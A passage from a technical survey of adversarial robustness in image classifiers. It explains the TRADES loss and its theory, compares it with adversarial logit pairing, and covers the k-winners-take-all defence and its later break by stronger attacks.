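Its lowest value is 0.4, at α = 1. When α is zero or below, the lowest value is 1, at α = 0. The wrong sign therefore raises the loss by at least 0.6 above its minimum, so the hinge loss passes the test at this η.

The function ψ gives a lower bound on the extra loss that comes with a given amount of extra error. H(η) is the lowest expected loss, and H⁻(η) is the lowest expected loss when the score has the wrong sign. Then ψ(θ) is the largest convex function that never exceeds H⁻ − H at η = (1 + θ)/2. In the example θ is 0.6, which is also the extra error from choosing the wrong sign, since the classifier is then wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so if the average loss is 0.2 above its minimum, the error is at most 0.2 above its minimum. For the exponential loss, φ(α) = exp(−α), ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), so the same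 extra loss allows up to 0.6 of extra error.

### The two theorems

Let R_φ(f) be the average surrogate loss on unaltered inputs, and let a star mark the lowest value that any classifier could reach. Theorem 3.1 applies to any non-negative, classification-calibrated loss with φ(0) ≥ 1, any distribution of inputs and labels, and any λ > 0:

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E[ max_{x′} φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) ]

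Here x′ ranges over all points within ε of x. A classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error by at most the sum of two terms. One depends on the classifier's loss on unaltered inputs, and the other on how far an attacker can push its score towards the opposite sign.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Split robust error into natural error and boundary error. The theory of calibrated losses bounds the excess natural error by ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ).
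2. Bound the boundary error by the share of all inputs within ε of the decision boundary, including those the classifier gets wrong anyway. For each of these inputs, some x′ has a score of the opposite sign, which makes f(x)f(x′) negative.
3. Replace the count of such inputs with the loss. Each one adds 1 to the count, and φ is at least 1 there. Dividing by a positive λ never changes the sign of the product, so the bound holds for every λ.

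Theorem 3.2 concerns how tight this bound is. It adds the condition that φ fades to zero for large positive values. For any θ between 0 and 1 and any small ξ > 0, there is then a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which R_rob(f) − R*_nat equals θ and

R_φ(f) − R*_φ ≤ ψ(θ − E[ max_{x′} φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) ]) + ξ

Rearranging Theorem 3.1 gives the same inequality in the opposite direction, without ξ. The two sides can therefore be arbitrarily close, so no uniformly better bound of this form can hold for every distribution and classifier.

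This result is narrower than "tight" may suggest. The proof uses an example with only two possible inputs and a classifier that gives both the same answer. This classifier has no decision boundary, so all of its robust error is natural error, and a very small λ brings the stability term close to zero. The example doesn't show that the stability term stays close to the boundary error of a realistic network.

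Zhang and colleagues also compared the two sides of Theorem 3.1 on the task of telling 1s from 3s in MNIST, with ε = 0.1 and the hinge loss. For four values of λ, the bound exceeded the measured quantity by 0.59 to 0.68 percentage points. This gap is small in absolute terms, but the task is so easy that the robust error at λ = 2 was only 0.57%, less than half the bound.

### From two classes to ten

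The theorems cover two-class problems, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes. They also concern averages over the population of images, whereas training uses only a sample. Zhang and colleagues left the extension to samples for future work. Their training loss omits ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and relies on λ to compensate. The bound also requires the worst point within ε of each image, which an attack on a deep network may not find.

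For more than two classes, they replaced φ with a multi-class loss and called the extension a heuristic. The usual version, which *SORA* (2026) also gives, has cross-entropy as the clean term and KL divergence as the stability term:

CE(p(x), y) + β · max_{x′} KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

Here p(x) is the network's output on the clean image, p(x′) is its output on the attacked copy, and β = 1/λ. In the theorem, λ rescales the scores inside the loss, but here it rescales the whole stability term, so β is better understood as a setting to tune than as a value derived from the theorem.

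Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked copy. The cross-entropy on the clean image is 0.105, and the KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.226. The TRADES loss is then 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 6. PGD adversarial training would use only the cross-entropy on the attacked copy, which is 0.51.

### The training loop

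For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ε = 0.031 and ten attack steps of size 0.007. Each update works like this:

1. Take a batch of 128 images with their labels.
2. Copy each image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the outputs on the image and its copy, and its gradient with respect to the copy's pixels.
4. Move every value in the copy by 0.007 in the direction of the gradient's sign, then correct any value that has left the allowed range.
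5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the copy has taken ten steps.
6. Compute the TRADES loss from the clean images, their labels and the attacked copies, and use its gradient to update the weights.

The noise in step 2 is about one-thirtieth of ε, so it hardly changes the image, but the attack can't start without it. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two outputs are identical, so it is at a minimum at the clean image and its gradient there is zero. An attack that started at the clean image would stay there for all ten steps. With the noise, the gradient is small but not zero, and because PGD uses only its sign, the first step is already full size. An attack that used cross-entropy wouldn't need the noise, because the gradient of cross-entropy at the clean image is generally not zero.

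The label y appears only in the clean term. The stability term compares two outputs of the same network, so it also works on unlabelled images, and later work used this to add training data. For the same reason, the term doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the network classifies a clean picture of a cat as a dog, the stability term is lower if the network still outputs "dog" under attack.

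### How TRADES differs from adversarial logit pairing

TRADES was not the first method to push clean and attacked outputs together. In March 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow had proposed adversarial logit pairing (ALP) in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. It adds a penalty on the squared difference between the logits of an image and those of its attacked copy:

training loss + λ · ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

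Here λ weights the penalty, as β does in TRADES. ALP finds x′ with an attack on the cross-entropy loss but then penalises the gap between logits, whereas in TRADES the attack raises the same quantity that training then lowers. ALP also compares logits where TRADES compares probabilities, so it can penalise changes that don't affect the probabilities. For example, if an attack changes the logits from 10, 8 and 2 to 13, 11 and 5, the KL divergence is zero but the squared difference is 27.

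Kannan and colleagues reported that ALP raised ImageNet accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9% under targeted white-box attacks at ε = 16/255. Their attacks took at most ten steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the released model and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. In 98.6% of cases, the network gave the wrong answer that the attacker had chosen. Plots showed that the loss around test images was bumpier than for an ordinary network, so the attack needed more steps. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

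Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the idea more widely in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They trained their own networks and attacked them with many restarts. The table gives their results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 16/255, twice the usual limit.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, with ALP | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
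| Half adversarial, no ALP | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half adversarial, with ALP | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| All adversarial, no ALP | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| All adversarial, with ALP | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Every network looked more robust under the short attack than it was. Under the strong attack, ALP still helped by about three points when half the training images were adversarial, but not when all of them were. The network in the first row is the closest to TRADES because it combines cross-entropy on clean images with a penalty on the difference between its outputs for clean and attacked images. It did at least as well as the others under the strong attack, which suggests the combination can provide real robustness.

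Two other methods from the ALP paper need less compute because they don't use an attack during training, but they did much worse. Clean logit pairing pushes the logits of two random clean images together, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On MNIST, logit squeezing appeared to give 70.6% accuracy under the default PGD attack, but Mosbach and colleagues reduced this to 5.0% with larger steps, more steps and 10,000 restarts. On CIFAR-10, the strong attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% for clean logit pairing and 1.7% for logit squeezing.

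Engstrom and colleagues had a more basic objection to ALP, which also applies to TRADES. In the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, the model trains only on attacked images, so adding clean images changes the objective. TRADES computes cross-entropy only on clean images. All of its robustness therefore has to come from the stability term, whose effectiveness depends on the strength of the attack used to compute it.

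### Original results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues first varied β on a ResNet-18. They measured robust accuracy with the PGD-20 settings given earlier.

| β | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As expected, each increase in the weight β raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, but the gains shrink relative to the losses. Going from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.2 points under attack and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Going from 1 to 5 adds 6.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, the same range of β raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, perhaps because the task is easier.

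Zhang and colleagues recommended values between 1 and 10 and used 1 and 6 in their main experiments on WRN-34-10, the same architecture as the wide network above. The table compares these two settings with the published PGD-trained network and with three other methods that add a penalty to the loss, which they trained themselves.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
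| Cross-entropy on both clean and attacked images | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| Stability training with random noise, no attack | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 95.34% | 0% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

With β = 1, TRADES beat PGD training by 1.3 points on clean images and 2.1 under attack. With β = 6, it was 9.6 points better than PGD training under attack and 2.4 points worse on clean images. Stability training (the row for random noise) also trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and an altered copy, but it makes the copy with random noise instead of an attack, and the resulting network had almost no robustness.

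The TRADES networks showed no obvious signs of gradient masking. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered each network's accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 56.43% with β = 6 and 48.90% with β = 1. Attacks transferred from other networks were much weaker than direct ones, as expected when gradients aren't masked. With β = 1, the network kept 70.14% accuracy against examples made on a PGD-trained network and 87.60% against examples made on an ordinary one.

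Some of the other attacks in the paper were too weak to be informative. Under one of them, the paper's version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, the network with β = 1 scored 84.03% and the one with β = 6 scored 81.24%, the reverse of their order under PGD. Each score is within five points of that network's clean accuracy, so this test mostly measured how well the networks classify ordinary images.

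The TRADES paper compared its new networks with a PGD-trained network that another group had trained earlier, so some of the gain could come from other differences in training. Later studies compared the methods under matched settings and with AutoAttack. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, TRADES had almost no advantage even in the original paper, scoring 96.07% against 96.01% for PGD training.

### The NeurIPS 2018 competition

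TRADES won a public contest, the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, before the paper appeared. The contest used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Attackers could see only the label a model returned, so they had to use black-box attacks. A model's score was the size of the change needed to make it fail, so a higher score was better. According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Robust Model Track*, the organisers tested every defence against the five best attacks submitted so far and updated those five every two weeks.

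The TRADES entry came first among about 2,000 submissions. On average, attackers needed an ℓ2 change 11.41% larger to fool it than to fool the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues also won the track for targeted attacks by making adversarial examples on a TRADES network and transferring them to the other entrants' models.

The result is valuable because rival teams designed the attacks, and they had a reason to make them strong. But it concerns ℓ2 changes and attackers who couldn't compute gradients, so it is only indirect evidence for the white-box ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10.

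### What KL divergence leaves out

Boundary error counts images whose predicted class changes, while KL divergence measures how much the predicted probabilities change. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.52 to 0.49 in a two-class problem. The predicted class changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.0018. If another attack lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.70, the prediction stays correct, but the KL divergence is 0.20, more than 100 times as large, so the stability term penalizes this change far more.

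*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports evidence of this kind of mismatch in adversarial training more generally. It compares the logits for clean images and their attacked copies. In ordinary training, the logits differ more when the attack succeeds than when it fails, but in adversarial training they differ less when it succeeds. Pushing the outputs for those images even closer together is therefore unlikely to be the best remedy, because the images may lie too near the decision boundary.

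The attack inside TRADES has a related weakness, because it searches for any large change in the output, even a harmless one. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.70 on the clean image, and the attacker can either raise it to 0.99 or lower it to 0.45. The KL divergence is 0.78 for the increase and 0.13 for the decrease. The attack therefore makes the network more confident in the right answer and misses the adversarial example.

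*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) changes the attack to avoid such cases, maximising the sum of the cross-entropy on the attacked copy and the KL divergence. In the example, the sum is 0.79 for the harmless change and 0.93 for the harmful one, so the attack picks the harmful one. The original KL attack remains in use, and *SORA* trains its TRADES baseline with ten steps of it and β = 6.

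### Runs that look more robust than they are

For several years, researchers treated TRADES as a dependable method. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong and colleagues (2021) found that TRADES could fit a training set with random labels, while PGD training could fail to converge. They attributed the difference to unstable gradients in PGD training.

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found a different kind of instability. Some TRADES runs converge to a network that looks robust under PGD but isn't. Its accuracy under PGD on validation images, which researchers hold back from training, is disproportionately high compared with its accuracy under AutoAttack on test images. Because AutoAttack is slow, researchers often use the PGD figure to choose between runs and could therefore keep such a network.

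The problem was more likely with a lower β, a smaller batch, a higher learning rate or more classes, as in CIFAR-100 compared with CIFAR-10. Even in these settings it doesn't appear in every run, so one good run doesn't show that a setting is safe. It may also have affected the β sweep above, because Zhang and colleagues tested small values of β with PGD-20 alone.

Li and colleagues attribute the overestimates to gradient masking, the shortcut that Tramèr and colleagues had described for FGSM training. Training with a multi-step attack makes this shortcut harder to find, but the 2024 results indicate that models can still learn it.

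To detect masking, they used a score based on the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how far an attack is from having converged. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the attacked image x′. For an ℓ∞ limit the score is

ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

This score estimates, from the gradient, how much further the loss can rise within the limit. With two inputs, ε = 0.1 and g = (3, −2), the score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 if the attack has changed the inputs by +0.1 and −0.1. If it has changed both by +0.1, the score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, because reversing the second change should raise the loss by another 0.4. On a smooth loss, PGD soon brings the score close to zero. A high score after the last step suggests that the gradient keeps changing direction and the attack can't converge.

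Some unstable runs recovered on their own later in training, and their measured robustness was no longer too high. These recoveries suggested adding Gaussian noise to the training images when the FOSC score passes a threshold, to move the network out of the masked state. Simpler options are to choose safer settings, such as a larger batch or a higher β, or to discard the run and train again. A higher β lowers clean accuracy, however, while noise can be added without changing β.

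The finding has had little follow-up. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, lists the safety of TRADES among five contradictions in the research literature. The paper also builds the FOSC score into a tool that screens networks before running slower attacks. Talluri reports that the screening was right about masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure excludes the networks it didn't flag, so a finished network with a low score still needs to be tested with AutoAttack.

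## May 2019: k-winners-take-all, an activation function meant to defeat gradient attacks

PGD training and TRADES both try to remove adversarial examples, which requires attacking every batch of training images. In *Resisting Adversarial Attacks by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) estimated that adversarial training is typically 10 to 20 times slower than ordinary training. They proposed leaving the adversarial examples in place but making them hard to find. They changed only the network's activation function, replacing it with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which makes the output jump so often as the image changes that the gradient should be of little use to an attacker.

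The k-winners-take-all activation function masks gradients deliberately, and it came a year after Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences that masked their gradients. Xiao and colleagues knew of those attacks and argued that their method would withstand them. Their revised paper, *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, appeared at ICLR in 2020.

### Keeping the k largest values in a layer

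A layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and passes the results through an activation function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest alone. K-WTA instead ranks all the values in the layer and keeps the k largest:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest values in y, and 0 otherwise

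k-WTA keeps a value or sets it to zero by comparing it with every other value in the layer, whereas ReLU uses only the value's own sign. Even a large positive value therefore becomes zero under k-WTA if k others are larger. If several values tie for the last of the k places, k-WTA keeps the one earliest in the list.

Layers differ in size, so Xiao and colleagues set the fraction of values each layer keeps, called the sparsity ratio γ, rather than a fixed number. A layer with N values keeps k = ⌊γN⌋ of them, where the brackets mean rounding down. The researchers found no clear gain from giving layers different ratios, so γ is the only new setting.

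A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each of its channels. Xiao and colleagues found that k-WTA worked best when it treated the whole output as one long list, rather than picking winners separately in each channel. The first layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 64 channels of 32 by 32 values, or 65,536 values, and k-WTA with γ = 0.1 keeps 6,553 of them. Since values from all parts of the image compete, a change in one corner can switch off a value that depends only on the opposite corner.

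Finding the k largest of N values doesn't require sorting them. A selection algorithm takes time proportional to N, written O(N), and so does ReLU. The network's matrix multiplications take much longer than either.

### How a tiny change becomes a large one

Suppose a layer with k = 2 has the values (3, 2.01, 2.00, −1), and the next layer multiplies them by the weights (1, 5, −5, 0) and adds the results. K-WTA keeps 3 and 2.01, so the sum is 3 + 10.05 = 13.05. Then a tiny change to the image swaps the two middle values. K-WTA again keeps 3 and 2.01, but the 2.01 now has the weight −5, so the sum is 3 − 10.05 = −7.05. ReLU keeps all three positive values in both cases, so its sum only moves from 3.05 to 2.95.

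At the moment of a swap, the value that drops out and the value that comes in are equal. If x* is their common value, and wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights on the outgoing and incoming values, the next layer's sum jumps by

(wⱼ − wᵢ) · x*

In the example, the jump is (−5 − 5) × 2, or about −20. The jump can be any size, because the two weights can differ by any amount. It also grows with x*, the k-th largest value in the layer, so a smaller γ gives larger jumps. If a layer's values follow a bell curve centred on zero, x* is about 0.84 standard deviations at γ = 0.2 and 1.28 at γ = 0.1. At γ = 0.5, x* is zero and k-WTA keeps the positive half of the values, as ReLU does.

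Xiao and colleagues describe the gradient as undefined, which is strictly true only at the jumps. Between them the network is linear, as a ReLU network is between its kinks, and an attacker can compute a valid gradient. But that gradient is accurate only within a very small region. Suppose the third weight in the example is 9 instead of −5. Based on the gradient, lowering the second value from 2.01 to 1.99 should reduce the sum from 13.05 to 12.95. Instead, the third value replaces the second, and the sum rises to 3 + 18 = 21. A very short step can't have such an effect in a ReLU network, because neighbouring linear regions join without a jump.

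### The predecessor: local winner-take-all

Researchers had already built winner-take-all networks, in which units compete, in the 1980s. These networks identified the largest of a set of numbers, or the k largest, but gave only yes-or-no outputs. In *Compete to Compute* (2013), Srivastava, Masci and colleagues adapted the idea for modern networks with a version that passes on the winning values. Their local winner-take-all (LWTA) divides a layer into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. Competition between neighbouring neurons in the brain inspired the method, and one aim was to stop networks from losing what they had learned earlier when the training data change, but it was not designed as a defence against attacks.

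With blocks of two, LWTA would keep 3 and 2.00 from the original example. Swapping the two middle values would change the sum only from −7 to −7.05, because they are in different blocks. LWTA's output jumps only when two values in the same block change order, whereas in k-WTA any value near the threshold can displace any other.

In a follow-up study, *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014), Srivastava and colleagues classified MNIST test digits using only a record of which units were active in a late layer, without their values. They compared each test digit's record with those of training digits. For an LWTA network, this gave 154 errors on 10,000 digits, against 142 for the network's own output. The set of winning units therefore held most of the information about the class, at least in that layer.

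### Theorem 1: the jumps are dense

Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer, even a small change to the input changes the set of winners. Take an input x with m values and a layer with l units, sparsity ratio γ below 0.48, biases of zero, and weights drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. Multiplying x by a positive number leaves the ranking of the units unchanged, so only the part of a change at right angles to x matters. Let d be the length of that part, scaled so that the part along x is x itself, and choose a threshold ρ between 0 and 1. The condition on the width is

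l ≥ C · (m / γρ) · log(m / γρ)

where C is a large constant. If it holds, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, every input x′ with d²/‖x‖² ≥ ρ has a different set of winners from x. (The formal version also assumes that no unit has unusually large weights, which is true with probability at least 0.99.)

A wider layer has more values near the threshold. Because these values are closer together, a smaller change can reorder them, so the layer satisfies the condition for a smaller ρ.

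However, the required width is far larger than that of a real network. A CIFAR-10 image has m = 3,072 values. If their root mean square is 0.5, the image has length 27.7, and shifting every value by 8/255 moves it by 1.74. Even if the whole shift is at right angles to the image, ρ is only about 0.004. With γ = 0.1, the formula then gives a width of about 120 million, multiplied by C, compared with the 65,536 values in the first layer of the ResNet-18. Much of this width is needed because the theorem covers every x′ at once. For a single fixed x′, the proof requires a width that grows with 1/γρ, without the factor m. The theorem also applies to one fully connected layer before training, while the defended networks have many convolutional layers with trained weights.

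None of this rules out dense jumps in narrower networks, and Xiao and colleagues found them in practice. They plotted the loss at 2,500 points around a test image, along the gradient direction and one random direction. The surface was spiky for k-WTA networks and smooth for ReLU networks.

Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the set of winners, not the predicted class. Adversarial examples may still exist within ε, and an attacker who can find them without a reliable local gradient will succeed. This is consistent with the defence's aim, but it makes a k-WTA network's robustness depend on which search methods attackers have.

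### Theorem 2: why the network can still be trained

Training also follows a gradient, and a small change to the weights can change the winners as easily as a small change to the image can. Xiao and colleagues argue that this does little harm to training, because different images share almost no winners in a wide layer.

Theorem 2 gives the ideal case. If the weights are again random, k is fixed and the layer is wide enough, then with high probability no unit is a winner for more than one training input. The theorem assumes that no two training inputs point in the same direction, so none is a brighter copy of another. Formally, the cosine of the angle between any two must be at most some α below 1.

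Another theorem shows why this would make training easy. For each input, one chosen winning unit has an outgoing weight equal to the desired output divided by the unit's value. All other outgoing weights are zero. The network then gives the right output for every input, because each chosen unit is active only for its own input.

Inputs can't all have separate sets of winners at the sparsity ratios that Xiao and colleagues used. If N inputs each have k winners and none overlap, the layer needs at least N · k units, so γ can be at most 1/N. At γ = 0.1, at most ten images can have non-overlapping sets, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would need γ to be at most 0.00002. The theorem allows this because it holds k fixed while the layer grows, which drives γ towards zero. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that real sets of winners overlap, though only weakly. At γ = 0.1, two unrelated sets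 would share about a tenth of their members.

Their practical explanation is more persuasive. A single weight update changes the winners for only a few images, and the training loss is a sum over many, so each jump has little effect on the total. When they plotted the loss against the weights during training, it was mostly smooth. Srivastava and colleagues had seen similar stability in an MNIST network without k-WTA. Between early passes through the data, an average unit switched on or off for up to 20% of the images, but this soon fell below 5%. In February 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence by averaging over many slightly altered copies of one image, which also smooths out the jumps.

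### Lowering γ during training

With γ at 0.2 or below, training converges slowly, because each image uses only a small part of the network and different images use different parts. Xiao and colleagues therefore start with a larger γ and reduce it gradually. For γ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the schedule is:

1. Train with γ = 0.2 for 50 passes through the data.
2. Lower γ by 0.005 and train for two more passes.
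3. Repeat step 2 until γ reaches 0.1, which takes 20 reductions and 40 passes.

This schedule gave higher clean and robust accuracy than training at the final γ from the start. They used it only for ordinary training. They adversarially trained k-WTA networks the same way as ReLU networks.

### Reported results on CIFAR-10

Xiao and colleagues tested each network with four attacks at ε = 0.031, all of which follow gradients:

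- **PGD** took 40 steps of size 0.003 from a random start.
- **The momentum attack**, a form of PGD that also uses the gradients from earlier steps, took 20 steps of the same size.
- **DeepFool**, which treats the network as linear near the image and heads for the closest decision boundary, took 20 steps.
- **The Carlini and Wagner attack**, which looks for the smallest successful change, ran for up to 20 iterations in each of five rounds. Each round used a different balance between keeping the change small and fooling the network.

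The k-winners-take-all paper reports accuracy under the single attack that was most effective overall. This is more lenient than AutoAttack's rule, which counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack. The paper used eight-step PGD for adversarial training and β = 6 for TRADES. The table gives the results for ResNet-18.

| Training | Activation | Clean | Under the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
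| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | LWTA, γ = 0.1 | 82.8% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | 91.7% | 4.2% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| PGD | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| PGD | LWTA, γ = 0.1 | 71.4% | 46.6% |
| PGD | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | 81.4% | 47.4% |
| PGD | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 76.6% | 55.0% |

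Without adversarial training, k-WTA was a weak defence at this ε, with 13.1% robust accuracy against 43.6% for PGD training with ReLU. The paper claimed more for k-WTA combined with adversarial training. Replacing ReLU with k-WTA at γ = 0.1 added 7.1 points to the robust accuracy of PGD training and 5.2 points to that of TRADES, but lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 and 3.1 points. This brought PGD training with k-WTA close to TRADES with ReLU on both measures. At γ = 0.1, k-WTA also beat LWTA, by 6.5 points on clean images and 9.4 under attack with ordinary training, and by 7.5 and 4.1 points with PGD training.

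The gains were similar on other architectures. With PGD training, k-WTA at γ = 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 43.1% to 50.4% on WRN-22-10 and from 46.3% to 52.4% on DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a k-WTA network with ordinary training scored 62.2% under 20-step PGD, while the ReLU version scored 0.0%. With PGD training, the k-WTA network scored 96.4% and the ReLU network scored 95.0%.

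The first version of the paper also described k-WTA without adversarial training as comparable to adversarially trained ReLU networks, but this held only for very small changes to the input. On WRN-22-10 at ε = 1/255, k-WTA scored 74.6% under PGD-20 and the adversarially trained ReLU network scored 80.0%. At 8/255, k-WTA scored 22.5% and the ReLU network 43.1%.

### The effect of γ

Xiao and colleagues lowered γ step by step from 0.2 on three architectures and tested each network with PGD-20 at ε = 8/255. Clean accuracy hardly changed and robust accuracy rose until γ reached about 0.1, but both fell sharply at lower values.

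They explain the peak by two opposing effects. A smaller γ makes each jump larger, which hinders the attacker. But by Theorem 1, a smaller γ also requires a wider layer for the same density of jumps, so in a layer of fixed width the jumps become sparser. This leaves larger regions where the gradient is reliable. Clean accuracy falls because a network that keeps very few values can represent less.

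### Why earlier attacks were not expected to work

Athalye and colleagues had two main tools against masked gradients. The first, averaging over several runs, defeats randomised defences, but k-WTA has no randomness, so every run on the same image gives the same gradient. The second, BPDA, replaces a layer that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation. Xiao and colleagues considered this "extremely hard, if not impossible" for k-WTA. Thermometer encoding blocks the gradient only at the start of the network, but k-WTA puts a discontinuity in every layer, and a slight change to the winners in an early layer can change the winners in all later ones. A smooth approximation would have to reproduce these changes. This was a judgement about what attackers could build, and neither theorem directly supports it.

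They also ran transfer attacks, which don't need the target's gradient. They made adversarial examples on each of four kinds of ResNet-18 and tried them on all four, using two separately trained copies when the source and target were the same kind. The table gives the target's accuracy, with γ = 0.1 for k-WTA.

| Target | Source: ReLU | Source: k-WTA | Source: ReLU, PGD-trained | Source: k-WTA, PGD-trained |
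|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4.8% | 75.5% | 59.4% | 84.7% |
| k-WTA | 61.2% | 71.2% | 67.8% | 86.4% |
| ReLU, PGD-trained | 62.7% | 80.9% | 61.6% | 78.6% |
| k-WTA, PGD-trained | 79.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 67.2% |

Xiao and colleagues considered an attack from a separately trained copy the strongest black-box attack. k-WTA withstood it much better than ReLU with ordinary training (71.2% versus 4.8%) and somewhat better with PGD training (67.2% versus 61.6%). They concluded that the adversarial examples of k-WTA and ReLU networks are largely separate.

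The poor transfer in the table could also be due to weak source examples rather than a robust target. Examples from a ReLU network did more damage to the ordinarily trained k-WTA network than examples from another k-WTA network did. An attack on a k-WTA source has to follow the same unreliable gradient as a direct attack, and the examples it finds may depend on jumps specific to that source's weights.

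The first version of the paper included two attacks that query the target directly without using gradients. Random noise, with 1,000 samples per image, produced no adversarial examples. A faster successor to the Boundary Attack, limited to 1,000 evaluations, left an ordinarily trained k-WTA network with 66.2% accuracy and its ReLU counterpart with 19.7%. But the attack was too weak at this budget to reveal much, because it left a PGD-trained ReLU network with 73.3% accuracy, while PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 42.9%.

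That version also contained a warning sign of gradient masking. A PGD-trained DenseNet-121 with k-WTA at γ = 0.09 scored 66.2% under white-box PGD but 58.3% under a transfer attack from a PGD-trained ReLU network. Xiao and colleagues noticed that the black-box attack was stronger, and suggested that this was possible because they had designed k-WTA specifically against gradient-based attacks. They did not consider it a general pattern, since white-box attacks were still the most effective against most of their networks.

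## February 2020: direct attacks break k-winners-take-all

In February 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from recent machine learning conferences, including k-WTA. By then nearly all designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which hardly any had done in 2017, but Tramèr and colleagues still found stronger attacks on all thirteen.

They chose k-WTA as an extreme case because Xiao and colleagues had deliberately made its gradients hard to follow, whereas many defences do this by accident. If k-WTA had withstood the attacks, it would have contradicted the common view that gradient masking gives no real protection.

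### Gaps in the original tests

The biggest gap in the evaluation was the lack of strong attacks that query the network without using its gradient. Xiao and colleagues had assumed that black-box attacks are generally weaker because the attacker knows less. Tramèr and colleagues give a counterexample in which the logits of an undefended network are rounded very finely. Every gradient is then zero or undefined, so PGD fails, but an attacker can still compare the outputs for two nearby images to see which way the scores move. The first version of the k-WTA paper had included a decision-based attack, but with only 1,000 evaluations per image. Such attacks can match gradient attacks if they run until they stop improving, which usually takes far more evaluations.

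The published paper relied on transfer attacks instead, and described examples made on an independently trained copy of the target as the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights can differ greatly internally, so examples often fail to transfer. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute the claim that k-WTA has roughly 50% robust accuracy.

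Xiao and colleagues' main results show how weak these attacks were. Examples made on VGG-19, another common image classifier, left the PGD-trained k-WTA network with 73.4% accuracy and its ReLU counterpart with 71.0%. White-box attacks reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to 43.6%.

The white-box tests had problems too. The attacks took only 20 to 40 steps, and nobody repeated them from new starting points. Such restarts can often lower accuracy by another ten percentage points or more. The paper also had no plot of accuracy against ε, although such a plot helps to reveal gradient masking.

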